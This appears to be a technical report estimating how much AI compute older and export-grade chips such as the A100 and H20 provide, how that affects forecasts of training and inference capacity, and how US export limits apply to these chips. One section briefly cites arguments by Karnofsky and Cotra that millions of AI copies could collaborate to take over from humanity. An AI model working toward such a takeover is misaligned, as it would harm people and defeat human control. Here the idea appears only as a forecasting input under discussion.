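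If chip sales stopped growing, the stock of chips would age over several years. For example, if the stock had been growing 3.3 times a year and annual sales then stayed flat, chips more than two years old would make up 42% of the stock after two years and 63% after four, assuming no retirements. A good estimate of service life is therefore necessary for forecasts in which chip production levels off, but makes little difference to forecasts of continued rapid growth.

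In the sales record, chips sold by the end of 2023 made up 8% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, close to the 9% the formula predicts. The true share was probably slightly higher, since the record lacks early sales by several makers. By September 2026, chips more than two years old made up about 13% of a rough total of 39 million H100e. The share of older chips rose because growth slowed.

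Individual chip generations show the same effect. In Epoch AI's earlier estimate, the V100's generation fell from 96% of NVIDIA's total operation rate in early 2020 to 50% in mid-2021 and 2% at the end of 2024. Its share fell almost entirely because NVIDIA's total grew roughly 60-fold, not because V100s left service.

### Counting by memory bandwidth

The age formula does not cover the H20, a recent chip with a low operation rate. Counting the same chips by memory bandwidth gives a better idea of how much decode they can do. Epoch AI calls total bandwidth a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

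The table uses Epoch AI's unit counts for NVIDIA chips sold from January 2022 to late October 2025. The power figures are each chip's rated maximum and exclude cooling and the rest of the server.

| Chips | Units (millions) | H100e (millions) | Bandwidth (million TB/s) | Power (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| H20 | 1.50 | 0.22 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| H100, H200 and H800 | 4.42 | 4.42 | 16.6 | 3.1 |
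| B200 and B300 | 2.54 | 6.41 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| All four groups | 9.47 | 11.38 | 44.9 | 7.3 |
| Share of A100, A800 and H20 | 27% | 5% | 18% | 14% |

The A100s, A800s and H20s make up more than a quarter of the chips but only 5% of the total operation rate. They provide 18% of the total memory bandwidth, with the H20 alone accounting for 13 percentage points. The 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to about 220,000 H100s by operation rate and 1.8 million by memory bandwidth.

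The recount rests on several assumptions:

- Every chip sold is installed and still running.
- The bandwidths are those in the first section's table, and all A100s have 80 GB of memory.
- The A800 has the same bandwidth as the A100, and the H800 has the same bandwidth as the H100.
- Each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e instead of the 2.3 given earlier, because Epoch AI uses the slightly faster version in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks.
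- 1.2 million of the Hopper chips are H200s.

The last assumption is needed because Epoch AI's sales data combine the H100 and H200, although the H200's memory is 43% faster. In a separate study of memory bandwidth, Epoch AI assumes the H200 made up about 5% of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024, 25% in the third, 55% in the fourth and 85% in early 2025. Keeping the share at 85% after that gives 1.2 million H200s. The exact number matters little, since the A100s and H20s would have 19% of the bandwidth with no H200s and 17% with 2 million.

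The number of A100s is a bigger problem because the estimates disagree. Epoch AI's earlier estimate put the total compute of the A100's generation of chips at 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the end of 2024, after subtracting failed chips. That is equivalent to 2.6 million A100s, compared with 1.02 million in the newer data. Sales before 2022 explain about 700,000 of the difference, which leaves about 900,000 unexplained.

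Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the method. The earlier estimate took its mix of chips from a database of known computing clusters that covered only about a fifth of spending. The newer one uses NVIDIA's own comments on what it was selling, so it is likely more accurate for sales since 2022. But Huang's disclosures do not cover the A100, so the number of A100s remains uncertain. If there are 2.6 million, the combined share of A100s and H20s rises from 5% to 9% by operation rate and from 18% to 23% by bandwidth.

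The A100s and H20s make up a smaller share of both bandwidth and compute when other makers' chips are included. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, with a 90% interval of 68 to 75 million. The A100s and H20s provide 8 million TB/s, or about 11% of that. Their compute is 0.54 million H100e, about 3% of the total of 20 million H100e.

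### What the chips can actually do

An H20's real output usually lies between its H100e and bandwidth estimates. In the earlier calculations for a 30-billion-parameter model, an H20 did about a quarter as much work as an H100 when summarising long documents and nearly 90% as much when writing long answers to short questions. At those rates, 1.5 million H20s would do the work of about 370,000 H100s on summaries or 1.3 million on long answers. Both figures fall between the H100e count of 220,000 and the bandwidth count of 1.8 million.

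The same calculations give a much narrower range for the A100. The 1.02 million A100s and A800s would do the work of about 410,000 H100s on summaries and 600,000 on long answers. Converting by operation rate gives 320,000 H100s, and converting by bandwidth gives about 610,000. The choice of unit therefore affects estimates of export-grade compute much more than estimates of compute from old flagship chips.

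Operation rate and bandwidth both overstate how much older chips contribute when running the largest models. Hopper chips have 41% of the combined operation rate of the Hopper and Blackwell chips in the table, and 45% of their bandwidth. In the SemiAnalysis benchmark of DeepSeek R1 at 54 tokens per second per user, each Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack produced about 11 times as many tokens as an H100. If all the Hopper and Blackwell chips ran that model at those rates, the Hopper chips would produce only about 14% of the tokens. They would produce 33% on Llama 3.3 70B at 38 tokens per second, where a Blackwell chip produced 3.5 times as many tokens as an H100. Both percentages are somewhat too low because the calculation uses the H100's rate for H200s.

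Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operation rate. By this measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6. If both rates describe the total stock, the age formula implies that chips more than a year old provide 22% of the capacity for agentic inference but 38% of the 8-bit compute. Switching from operation rate to a more realistic measure therefore won't necessarily increase older chips' estimated share.

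### Which chips count

Some forecasts count only chips above a minimum specification. Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, for example, treats only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,000 as relevant to AI. The A100 qualifies because it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 312 × 16, or 4,992. The H20 is excluded because its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368.

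Leaving out the H20 removes 2% of the operation rate of the NVIDIA chips in the table but 13% of their bandwidth. This exclusion rule is reasonable for forecasting training compute, because few developers would choose H20s for a large training run. It is less suitable for forecasting how many copies of a model the world can run, because it keeps the A100 but drops the H20, which has twice the A100's bandwidth.

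The effect is much larger for China, where NVIDIA sold the A800, H800 and H20. H20s account for 59% of the three products' combined operation rate and 90% of their combined bandwidth. A forecast that used the AI 2027 rule would therefore miss most of the decode capacity that NVIDIA legally sold to Chinese companies in those years. China also gets compute from Huawei's chips, foreign cloud services and smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not include smuggled chips in its figures for Chinese owners.

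Which chips count also depends on the exact cut-off. A minimum TPP of 5,000 would exclude NVIDIA's A100 (4,992) and the Siyuan 590 from the Chinese maker Cambricon (4,493), but keep Huawei's Ascend 910B (5,120). With no other conditions, it would also admit NVIDIA's RTX 5090 (6,704), even though that card has a third of the H20's memory and no NVLink. A minimum bandwidth of 3 TB per second would keep NVIDIA's H20 but exclude the A100.

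The definition of an older chip has an even larger effect. If Hopper chips count as older, then older and lower-grade chips made up 44% of the operation rate and 55% of the bandwidth of the NVIDIA chips sold by October 2025. They amounted to 5 million H100e, or about 25% of all makers' compute at the end of 2025. Their share had fallen to about 13% by September 2026, assuming few new Hopper sales.

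Hopper sales have not stopped completely. Reuters reported that NVIDIA had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the start of 2026, when the US government was preparing to allow sales to China. Epoch AI's totals leave out unsold stock, so these chips would be counted only when sold, more than a year after NVIDIA moved most of its production to Blackwell.

Among other makers' older and lower-grade chips, the largest group is Google's TPU v5e, a small inference chip from 2023. Google received about 2.4 million of them, and each counts as 0.2 H100e, for a total of 470,000 H100e. Together with the A100s, H20s, Google's older TPUs, Amazon's first Trainium and Inferentia chips and Huawei's 910B, they add up to about 1.45 million H100e, or 7% of the total at the end of 2025. The Amazon figure is especially uncertain, since Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 ranges from 200,000 to 1 million chips.

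### Chips sold and chips running

Chips go into use some time after their maker records the sale. NVIDIA and Broadcom record revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customers, which are often server assemblers. The assembler then builds the servers, and the final owner installs them and connects power, cooling and networks. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and said by late 2025 that it had cut this to weeks, but these figures don't include the time chips spend with an assembler.

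Epoch AI estimates the number of running chips from earlier sales. If chips start work one quarter after the sale, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were. A given delay matters more when the stock grows faster, because recent sales make up more of the total. A six-month delay cuts the running stock by 45% if the total grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, and by 34% if it grows by a factor of 2.3.

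The delay also raises older chips' share of running compute, because it affects only new chips. Chips sold by the end of 2023 made up 8% of all compute sold by the end of 2025, but 10% of running compute if the delay is one quarter and 13% if it is two. The share for A100s and H20s rises from 2.7% to 3.4% with a one-quarter delay and to 4.5% with a two-quarter delay.

The table compares the installation delay with other possible corrections to the total of 20 million H100e.

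| Correction | Change in H100e |
|---|---|
| Leave out chips not yet running | −4 to −8 million |
| Add makers that Epoch AI does not track | up to about +2 million |
| Assume that owners have retired all chips sold before 2024 | −1.6 million |
| Use Huang's figure for Blackwell sales | +1.2 million |
| Add NVIDIA chips sold before 2022 | +0.3 million |
| Leave out the H20 | −0.2 million |

Installation delay is the largest of these effects, at 7 to 15 times the combined compute of all A100s and H20s. Using out-of-date sales data causes an even larger error, because companies probably bought about 19 million H100 equivalents between January and September 2026, nearly as much as in the previous four years together. Anyone estimating the world's AI compute should first establish the date of the sales data and the share of chips already running, since no plausible assumption about how long A100s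 last would change the total as much.

The share of the world's AI compute that comes from older and lower-grade chips depends most on the unit used to measure compute and on which chips are included. Installation delay can raise the A100s' and H20s' share by about two percentage points, while counting by bandwidth raises it by nearly nine. Including Hopper chips raises the share by about 22 points at the end of 2025, but this effect shrinks quickly as companies install more Blackwell chips and newer TPUs.

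## How does this change forecasts of what AI can do?

Forecasters use the compute stock to estimate how large a training run could be, how many copies of a finished model could run, and how fast those copies would be. Older chips barely affect the size of the largest training run, but they can noticeably increase the number of copies if the model fits on them and the copies don't have to be fast.

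### The largest training run

To estimate the size of the largest training run, a forecaster multiplies the compute stock by one developer's share of it, the fraction of that share spent on training, and the length of the run. In the compute forecast for AI 2027, Dean projects a run from April 2026 to March 2027, when the world has 38 million H100e. The leading company uses 14% of them and devotes 36% of its share to training, or 1.9 million H100e. At 40% of peak speed, these would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP over the run.

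The A100s and H20s make up about 3% of the stock, so including them would make such a run at most about 3% larger. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so 3% is roughly a week's growth. The actual gain would be smaller, because slow chips delay the fast ones in a training run.

A change of 3% is far smaller than other uncertainties. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that a network of US data centres could support training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a hundredfold range that depends mostly on how much power the network could get.

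Older chips could also help training indirectly, by taking over inference and freeing newer chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. If OpenAI had rented every A100 and A800 sold since 2022 and used them for inference on a small model, they would have done the work of 410,000 to 600,000 H100s, and OpenAI's R&D compute could have risen by 47% to 69%. That increase equals three to four months of growth in training compute. But no single company could get all those chips, and a tenth of them would provide the equivalent of only 10 to 15 days of growth.

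### Does training a model guarantee enough chips to run many copies?

An older argument holds that anyone who can afford to train a powerful model can immediately run a huge number of copies. It grew out of attempts to forecast when AI would transform the economy. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes estimating the cost of training a single model that would cause such a transformation if many copies were deployed everywhere.

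In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky used Cotra's work to estimate how many copies of the first human-level model could be run. He assumes that training the model takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running it takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The compute used for training could then run the model for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That number is equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky argues that so many AIs could defeat humanity if they worked together against it, even if none of them were cleverer than a person.

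In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra imagines a company deploying "hundreds of thousands or millions" of copies of a model. Cotra notes that the more compute a model took to train, the more chips are available to run it afterwards. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, based on projected cluster sizes for about 2027.

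The earlier approximations, 6ND FLOP to train a model with N parameters on D tokens and 2N to process each token afterwards, show why the number is so large. If the training run lasts T seconds, the same chips can then process

tokens per second = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T

The number of parameters cancels out. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* derives an equivalent formula and points out that larger models usually need more training data. If T stays the same, a developer that trains a larger model can therefore run more copies of it, even though each copy needs more compute.

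### A worked example

The first section's example model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 18 days, using 10,000 H100s. By the formula, those H100s can process about 29 million tokens per second, enough to run about 760,000 copies of the model at once at 38 tokens per second each.

At measured speeds, 10,000 H100s could run only about 54,000 copies, a fourteenth of the original estimate. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured for Llama 3.3 70B at the same speed per user, the chips would process about 18 million tokens per second, which is not far below the formula's result. But eight-ninths of those are prompt tokens that the model reads, so the chips would write only about 2 million tokens per second. The number of copies would be closer to the original estimate if they read little and wrote a lot.

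The calculation also assumes that only the training chips are available to run the model, which is usually far from true. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing it in 100 days at 40% of peak speed would take about 146,000 H100s. That is 8% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and about 1% of the 16 million H100 equivalents probably running worldwide. If every chip could run the model equally well, the world's chips could run about 100 times as many copies as the training cluster could.

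Older chips add only a few per cent to the total stock of AI compute. But the A100s and A800s sold since 2022 could do three to four times as much inference as a single training cluster of 146,000 H100s, at least with a small model.

The training chips may also be unavailable. A developer that rented them may have spent its budget, and one that owns them may want to start training the next model. If the new model were valuable enough, the developer could soon earn or raise the money for more chips.

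### Memory and longer reasoning

Karnofsky's estimate counts only operations. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, a single A100 could run three copies at its peak 16-bit rate. A footnote in Cotra's essay about memory leads to a very different conclusion for people who own fewer chips. If a model stores as much information as a human brain, which Cotra puts at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, it takes about 1,000 A100s just to hold it. Those 1,000 chips could use each parameter about 100 times as often as a brain uses each synapse, so they could run about 100 copies at human speed, while someone with 500 A100s could not run even one. Real models are still much smaller, but the same kind of limit applies to them.

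Developers also increasingly get better results by using more compute on each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, adds that this could make the first human-level systems much more expensive to run. This is a strong objection to Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies, which assumes that each copy needs only as much compute as a human-sized model running at human speed. The chips would still produce as many tokens, but each task would use more of them.

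Uncertainty about how many tokens a task takes affects these forecasts far more than the number of old chips does. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the same output equals that of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

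Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, and newer models will have changed it. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a rough estimate of the brain's, as some earlier forecasts did, gives only about 100,000 workers.

### The AI 2027 estimate

Dean's forecast goes further than most because it estimates both the number of AI copies and their speed, and counts chips by memory bandwidth. Dean expects the leading company to have 15% to 20% of the world's compute in 2027 and guesses that it will use 6% of that compute to run AI researchers. If it used more, Dean expects it would have more AI researchers than it could supply with compute for experiments.

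At the start of 2027, 300,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters write 230 tokens per second each. By the end of the year, 600,000 copies write 430 tokens per second each, partly because the company has more chips and partly because it has shrunk the model to 2 trillion parameters without making it less capable.

These copies run on a specialised inference chip, not on old chips. Dean imagines the company designing it with AI's help. Each one is a large package that costs $600,000 and has as much silicon as 60 H100s, 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB per second of bandwidth. It counts as 100 H100e by operation rate, but as 200 H100s by bandwidth. The company uses 4,000 of them for its AI researchers at the start of 2027 and 10,000 at the end.

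The figure of 230 tokens per second follows from Dean's other assumptions if the company spreads each stored model over four chips. The model takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter. It is shared by 300 copies, each a separate stream of text with about 25 GB of KV cache. To generate one token for every copy, the four chips read 5 TB of parameters and 7.5 TB of cache. Their combined bandwidth is 2,880 TB per second, so they can do this 230 times a second.

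However, counting by bandwidth doesn't show whether the chips can calculate fast enough. With all 10 trillion parameters active, each token takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second need 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Chips equivalent to 400,000 H100s have a peak 8-bit rate of 0.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The estimate works only if the chips also calculate at 4 bits, which doubles their peak rate, and reach nearly 90% of that peak. Dean's figures for early 2027 are therefore probably too high even for the chips the forecast assumes. The figures for the end of the year are easier to achieve because the model is smaller.

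### The same estimate with A100s

An A100 has nearly as much memory bandwidth relative to its operation rate as Dean's imagined chip, with 6.3 TB per second per H100e compared with 7.2. The table shows how many A100s it would take to meet each requirement, taken separately, for running Dean's 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second.

| Requirement | Total needed | A100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for 1,000 stored models and all caches | 12,500 TB | 156,000 |
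| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 million TB/s | 1.4 million |
| Arithmetic, with 8-bit integers | 1.4 × 10²¹ per second | 2.2 million |

The fleet would have to meet all three requirements, so it would need at least 2.2 million A100s. Estimates of how many exist range from about 1 million to 2.6 million, so one company would need most or all of them.

The A100s would be too slow even if the company could get that many. An A100 takes 40 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB of memory, so with its memory full it can generate no more than 25 tokens per second per copy. Generating 230 tokens per second allows about 4.3 milliseconds per token, and an A100 can read less than 9 GB in that time. To reach that speed, the company would have to spread each stored model and its caches over more than 1,400 chips, in about 180 servers.

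Those chips would have to exchange results several times in each of the model's 250 layers. Erdil's estimate of the waiting time implies that the exchanges would take nearly 4 milliseconds per token even among eight chips in one server. Messages between servers take much longer, so the chips could not reach 230 tokens per second.

A slower arrangement would work, in which each server holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. This requires little communication, but only one server at a time works on a given token. Eight A100s read 16 TB per second, so they take 0.31 seconds to read 5 TB of parameters, and each copy generates about three tokens per second. Dean treats 10 words per second as human thinking speed, so these copies would run at less than a quarter of that speed.

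There could be many copies, though. A group of 16 such servers can hold one stored model and the caches of about 200 copies. The A100s and A800s sold since 2022 would make up nearly 8,000 of these groups and could run about 1.7 million copies. That is more than five times Dean's 300,000, but together they would generate only 7% as many tokens as Dean's copies. Such a fleet might be useful for work that divides into many independent pieces, such as checking a large body of code, but it would be poor for research in which each step depends on the one before.

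Speed depends heavily on the size of the model. The same arrangement could run Dean's 2-trillion-parameter model from the end of 2027 at up to 16 tokens per second per copy, which is faster than a person thinks by Dean's standard. Old chips will become more useful for running capable models if developers can shrink those models as much as Dean expects, but A100s will run the best models only very slowly if those models keep growing.

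So far, the compute forecast has been more accurate than AI 2027 as a whole. Dean expected a total of 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's sales record shows about 20 million. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. This slower progress was evidently not due to the world having fewer chips than expected.

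### What extra chips are worth in time

A forecaster who has left out some chips will usually want to know how far this moves the forecast's dates. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year, it takes t years to become x times as large, where gᵗ = x. Therefore

time gained in years = ln(x) ÷ ln(g)

If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, a stock 20% larger than expected is ln(1.2) ÷ ln(3.3) = 0.15 years ahead of the forecast, or a little under two months. The table shows how many months late a forecast would be if it left out various groups of chips, or if the stock were larger than expected for another reason. In the table, x is the actual stock divided by the expected stock. If the forecast leaves out a group that makes up a share s of the total, x is 1 ÷ (1 − s). Shares are for the end of 2025.

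| Missing from the forecast | Growth of 3.3 times a year | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s and H20s, by operation rate (3% of the total) | 0.3 months | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A100s and H20s, by bandwidth (11%) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| A true stock 20% larger than the forecast | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| All older and lower-grade NVIDIA chips, including Hopper (25%) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| A true stock twice as large as the forecast | 7.0 | 9.1 | 20.5 |

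The bandwidth row assumes that total bandwidth grows as fast as the total operation rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists faster growth for agentic inference capacity, 4.6 times in a year. At that rate, 20% more capacity equals only about six weeks of growth.

Retiring old chips has a similarly small effect. If the stock grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, assuming that owners have scrapped every chip sold before 2024, rather than kept them all, shifts a forecast for the end of 2025 by less than a month.

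The time gained also shrinks as the stock grows. A fixed group of old chips that adds 20% today will add only 6% in a year at the same growth rate, a gain of about 18 days. Old chips would gain much more time if growth slowed sharply, for example because of limits on power or investment.

The conversion applies to forecasts of when the world can run a given amount of inference, but not to forecasts of when a model will first be able to do something new, because someone has to train that model before anyone can run it.

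### Who could use the extra compute?

The effect of older chips also depends on who owns them and which models those owners can run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the five developers that Epoch believes have the most compute, counting the chips they rent or use rather than those they own. The table gives Epoch's estimates for December 2025, and its last column shows each developer's share of running compute, assuming chips enter use one quarter after they are sold.

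| Developer | H100e, median | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together, the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. Epoch AI also concluded in an earlier analysis that they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. With a delay of two quarters, the share rises to about half.

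The estimates for OpenAI are the most reliable because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes, such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements. The figures probably leave out some chips that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Including these chips could add about a quarter to each company's total.

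Epoch AI thinks that much of the rest of the world's compute goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics. A frontier developer can still get some of it by paying more. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

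The largest developers' share of the world's compute has probably risen since 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI, while large cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year. If the top two developers had 20% of the world's compute and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. Older chips would then make up a larger part of the compute everyone else has.

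Frontier developers could use older chips for inference, which takes up a large part of their compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. R&D had the larger share in 2024, but the split was roughly even for 2025 as a whole. An even split makes economic sense if a developer can reach the same performance with either more training or more inference. In an example from Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, using 10 units of compute for training and 10 for inference gives users the same performance as using 100 for training and 1 for inference, with about a fifth of the total compute.

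Inference takes a larger share of compute than such figures suggest, because R&D includes a lot of text generation for reinforcement learning and synthetic training data. Dean guesses that OpenAI used 20% of its compute for synthetic data in 2024, 40% for training runs and 33% for serving customers. Older chips could do some of this text generation and some of the serving. For the largest models, however, a developer short of power or data-centre space would usually prefer new chips for both.

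Other owners can't run a closed model unless its developer gives them access, as OpenAI does with Microsoft. They can run open-weight models, which were about four months behind the best closed models in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Extra chips let these owners run more copies of open-weight models but don't narrow the gap.

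Demand for those copies is likely to be strong, since Epoch AI also found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But the four-month lag applies to the best open-weight models, which are often too large to run for someone with only a few old chips. Kimi K3, for example, needs at least three eight-chip A100 servers. Someone with one such server would have to run a smaller model, which would probably be more than four months behind.

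## Do export limits on chip performance restrict inference?

The US government decides which AI chips need an export licence mainly by how fast they do arithmetic, so its limits restrict training far more than decode. From late 2023 until April 2025, Chinese companies could buy H20s without a licence, although the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the banned H100. Since then, US and Chinese government decisions about individual chips have mattered more than the general limits. Separate US controls on memory have also limited the supply of Chinese-made inference chips.

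### TPP and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, applies two numerical tests to data-centre chips. The first is total processing performance (TPP), the peak operation rate times the bit length. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, exporters calculate TPP from the dense rate at every bit length the chip supports and use the highest result. The second is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres, excluding memory stacks.

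Under the limits of October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. BIS was expected to refuse most applications for a full licence. A weaker chip needs only an expedited licence if its TPP is 2,400 to 4,800 and its density is 1.6 to 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is 3.2 to 5.92. Gaming cards never need a full licence, and they need an expedited one only if their TPP is at least 4,800.

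CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 so that Chinese companies couldn't train large models by using more of the weaker chips. On its own, that limit would also have covered gaming cards and discontinued data-centre chips. The density test separates newer chips from older ones, which do less arithmetic per square millimetre.

The table applies both tests to five NVIDIA chips. The densities assume a logic area of 815 mm² for the V100, 826 for the A100 and 814 for the other three, which share one design.

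| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Licence for China, October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 TB/s | none |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 TB/s | full |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s | none |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s | full |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 TB/s | full |

The H20 is just below the limits that would have required an expedited licence, which were 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for performance density. A chip with the H20's TPP needs at least 740 mm² of logic to stay below the density limit, so NVIDIA had to use a large, expensive piece of silicon and slow it down. Neither limit covers memory, and BIS had just dropped its earlier limit on the links between chips, so NVIDIA could keep the H100's links and add faster memory. It takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100's arithmetic in a training run, but a single H20 has more memory bandwidth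 than an H100.

BIS said it chose the 2023 limits to cover chips that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily. In the official text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS also objects to China using advanced chips to deploy AI models for military purposes.

### The H20 from 2023 to 2025

Three weeks after BIS announced the new limits, the SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described the H20 as "perfectly straddling the line" on both tests. NVIDIA sold about a million H20s in 2024. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have stopped these sales, according to Tom's Hardware, but the government never enforced it.

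Another rule bars exports of chips such as the H20 for use in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer by the capacity of the whole installation, and the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculated that about 2,700 H20s would meet that definition. In spring 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million H20s on order, worth $16 billion. To comply, they would have had to spread the chips over nearly 500 separate data centres, so the institute argued that the order was probably illegal.

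On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. Mobile World Live reported that the government cited the risk that buyers would use them in a supercomputer. NVIDIA (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. Reuters' *Nvidia to launch cheaper AI chip for China* (2025) described the new restriction as a limit on memory bandwidth and said NVIDIA was preparing a replacement. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's New China AI Chip Reportedly Ditches TSMC's CoWoS, HBM* (2025) said the replacement would reportedly cost over 30% less and do without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that data-centre chips use. Without HBM, it would lack the H20's main advantage for inference.

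In July, the Trump administration reversed its decision as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune (2025) reported. The administration also let AMD resume sales of a similar chip, the MI308, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) says Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20 and another scaled-down NVIDIA chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives.

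### The H200 and the limit on memory bandwidth

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell H200s to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200, which has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, qualifies, but the B200 exceeds both limits.

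The bandwidth figure only distinguishes among chips that already need a licence. Under the general tests, a chip with low TPP and performance density needs no licence, however fast its memory is. A notice the government sent to NVIDIA individually in 2025 prevents it from freely selling another H20. BIS did not add bandwidth to the general tests.

BIS's conditions require that exports not delay orders from US customers and that an independent US laboratory check samples from every shipment. The combined TPP of a product's exports to China also may not exceed half the combined TPP of its sales to US customers. A new chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, could not meet this last condition because it would have no US sales.

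In July 2026, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*), even though the US had issued new licences for more buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August, Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. The US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

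By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters, cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On November 17, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason for the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

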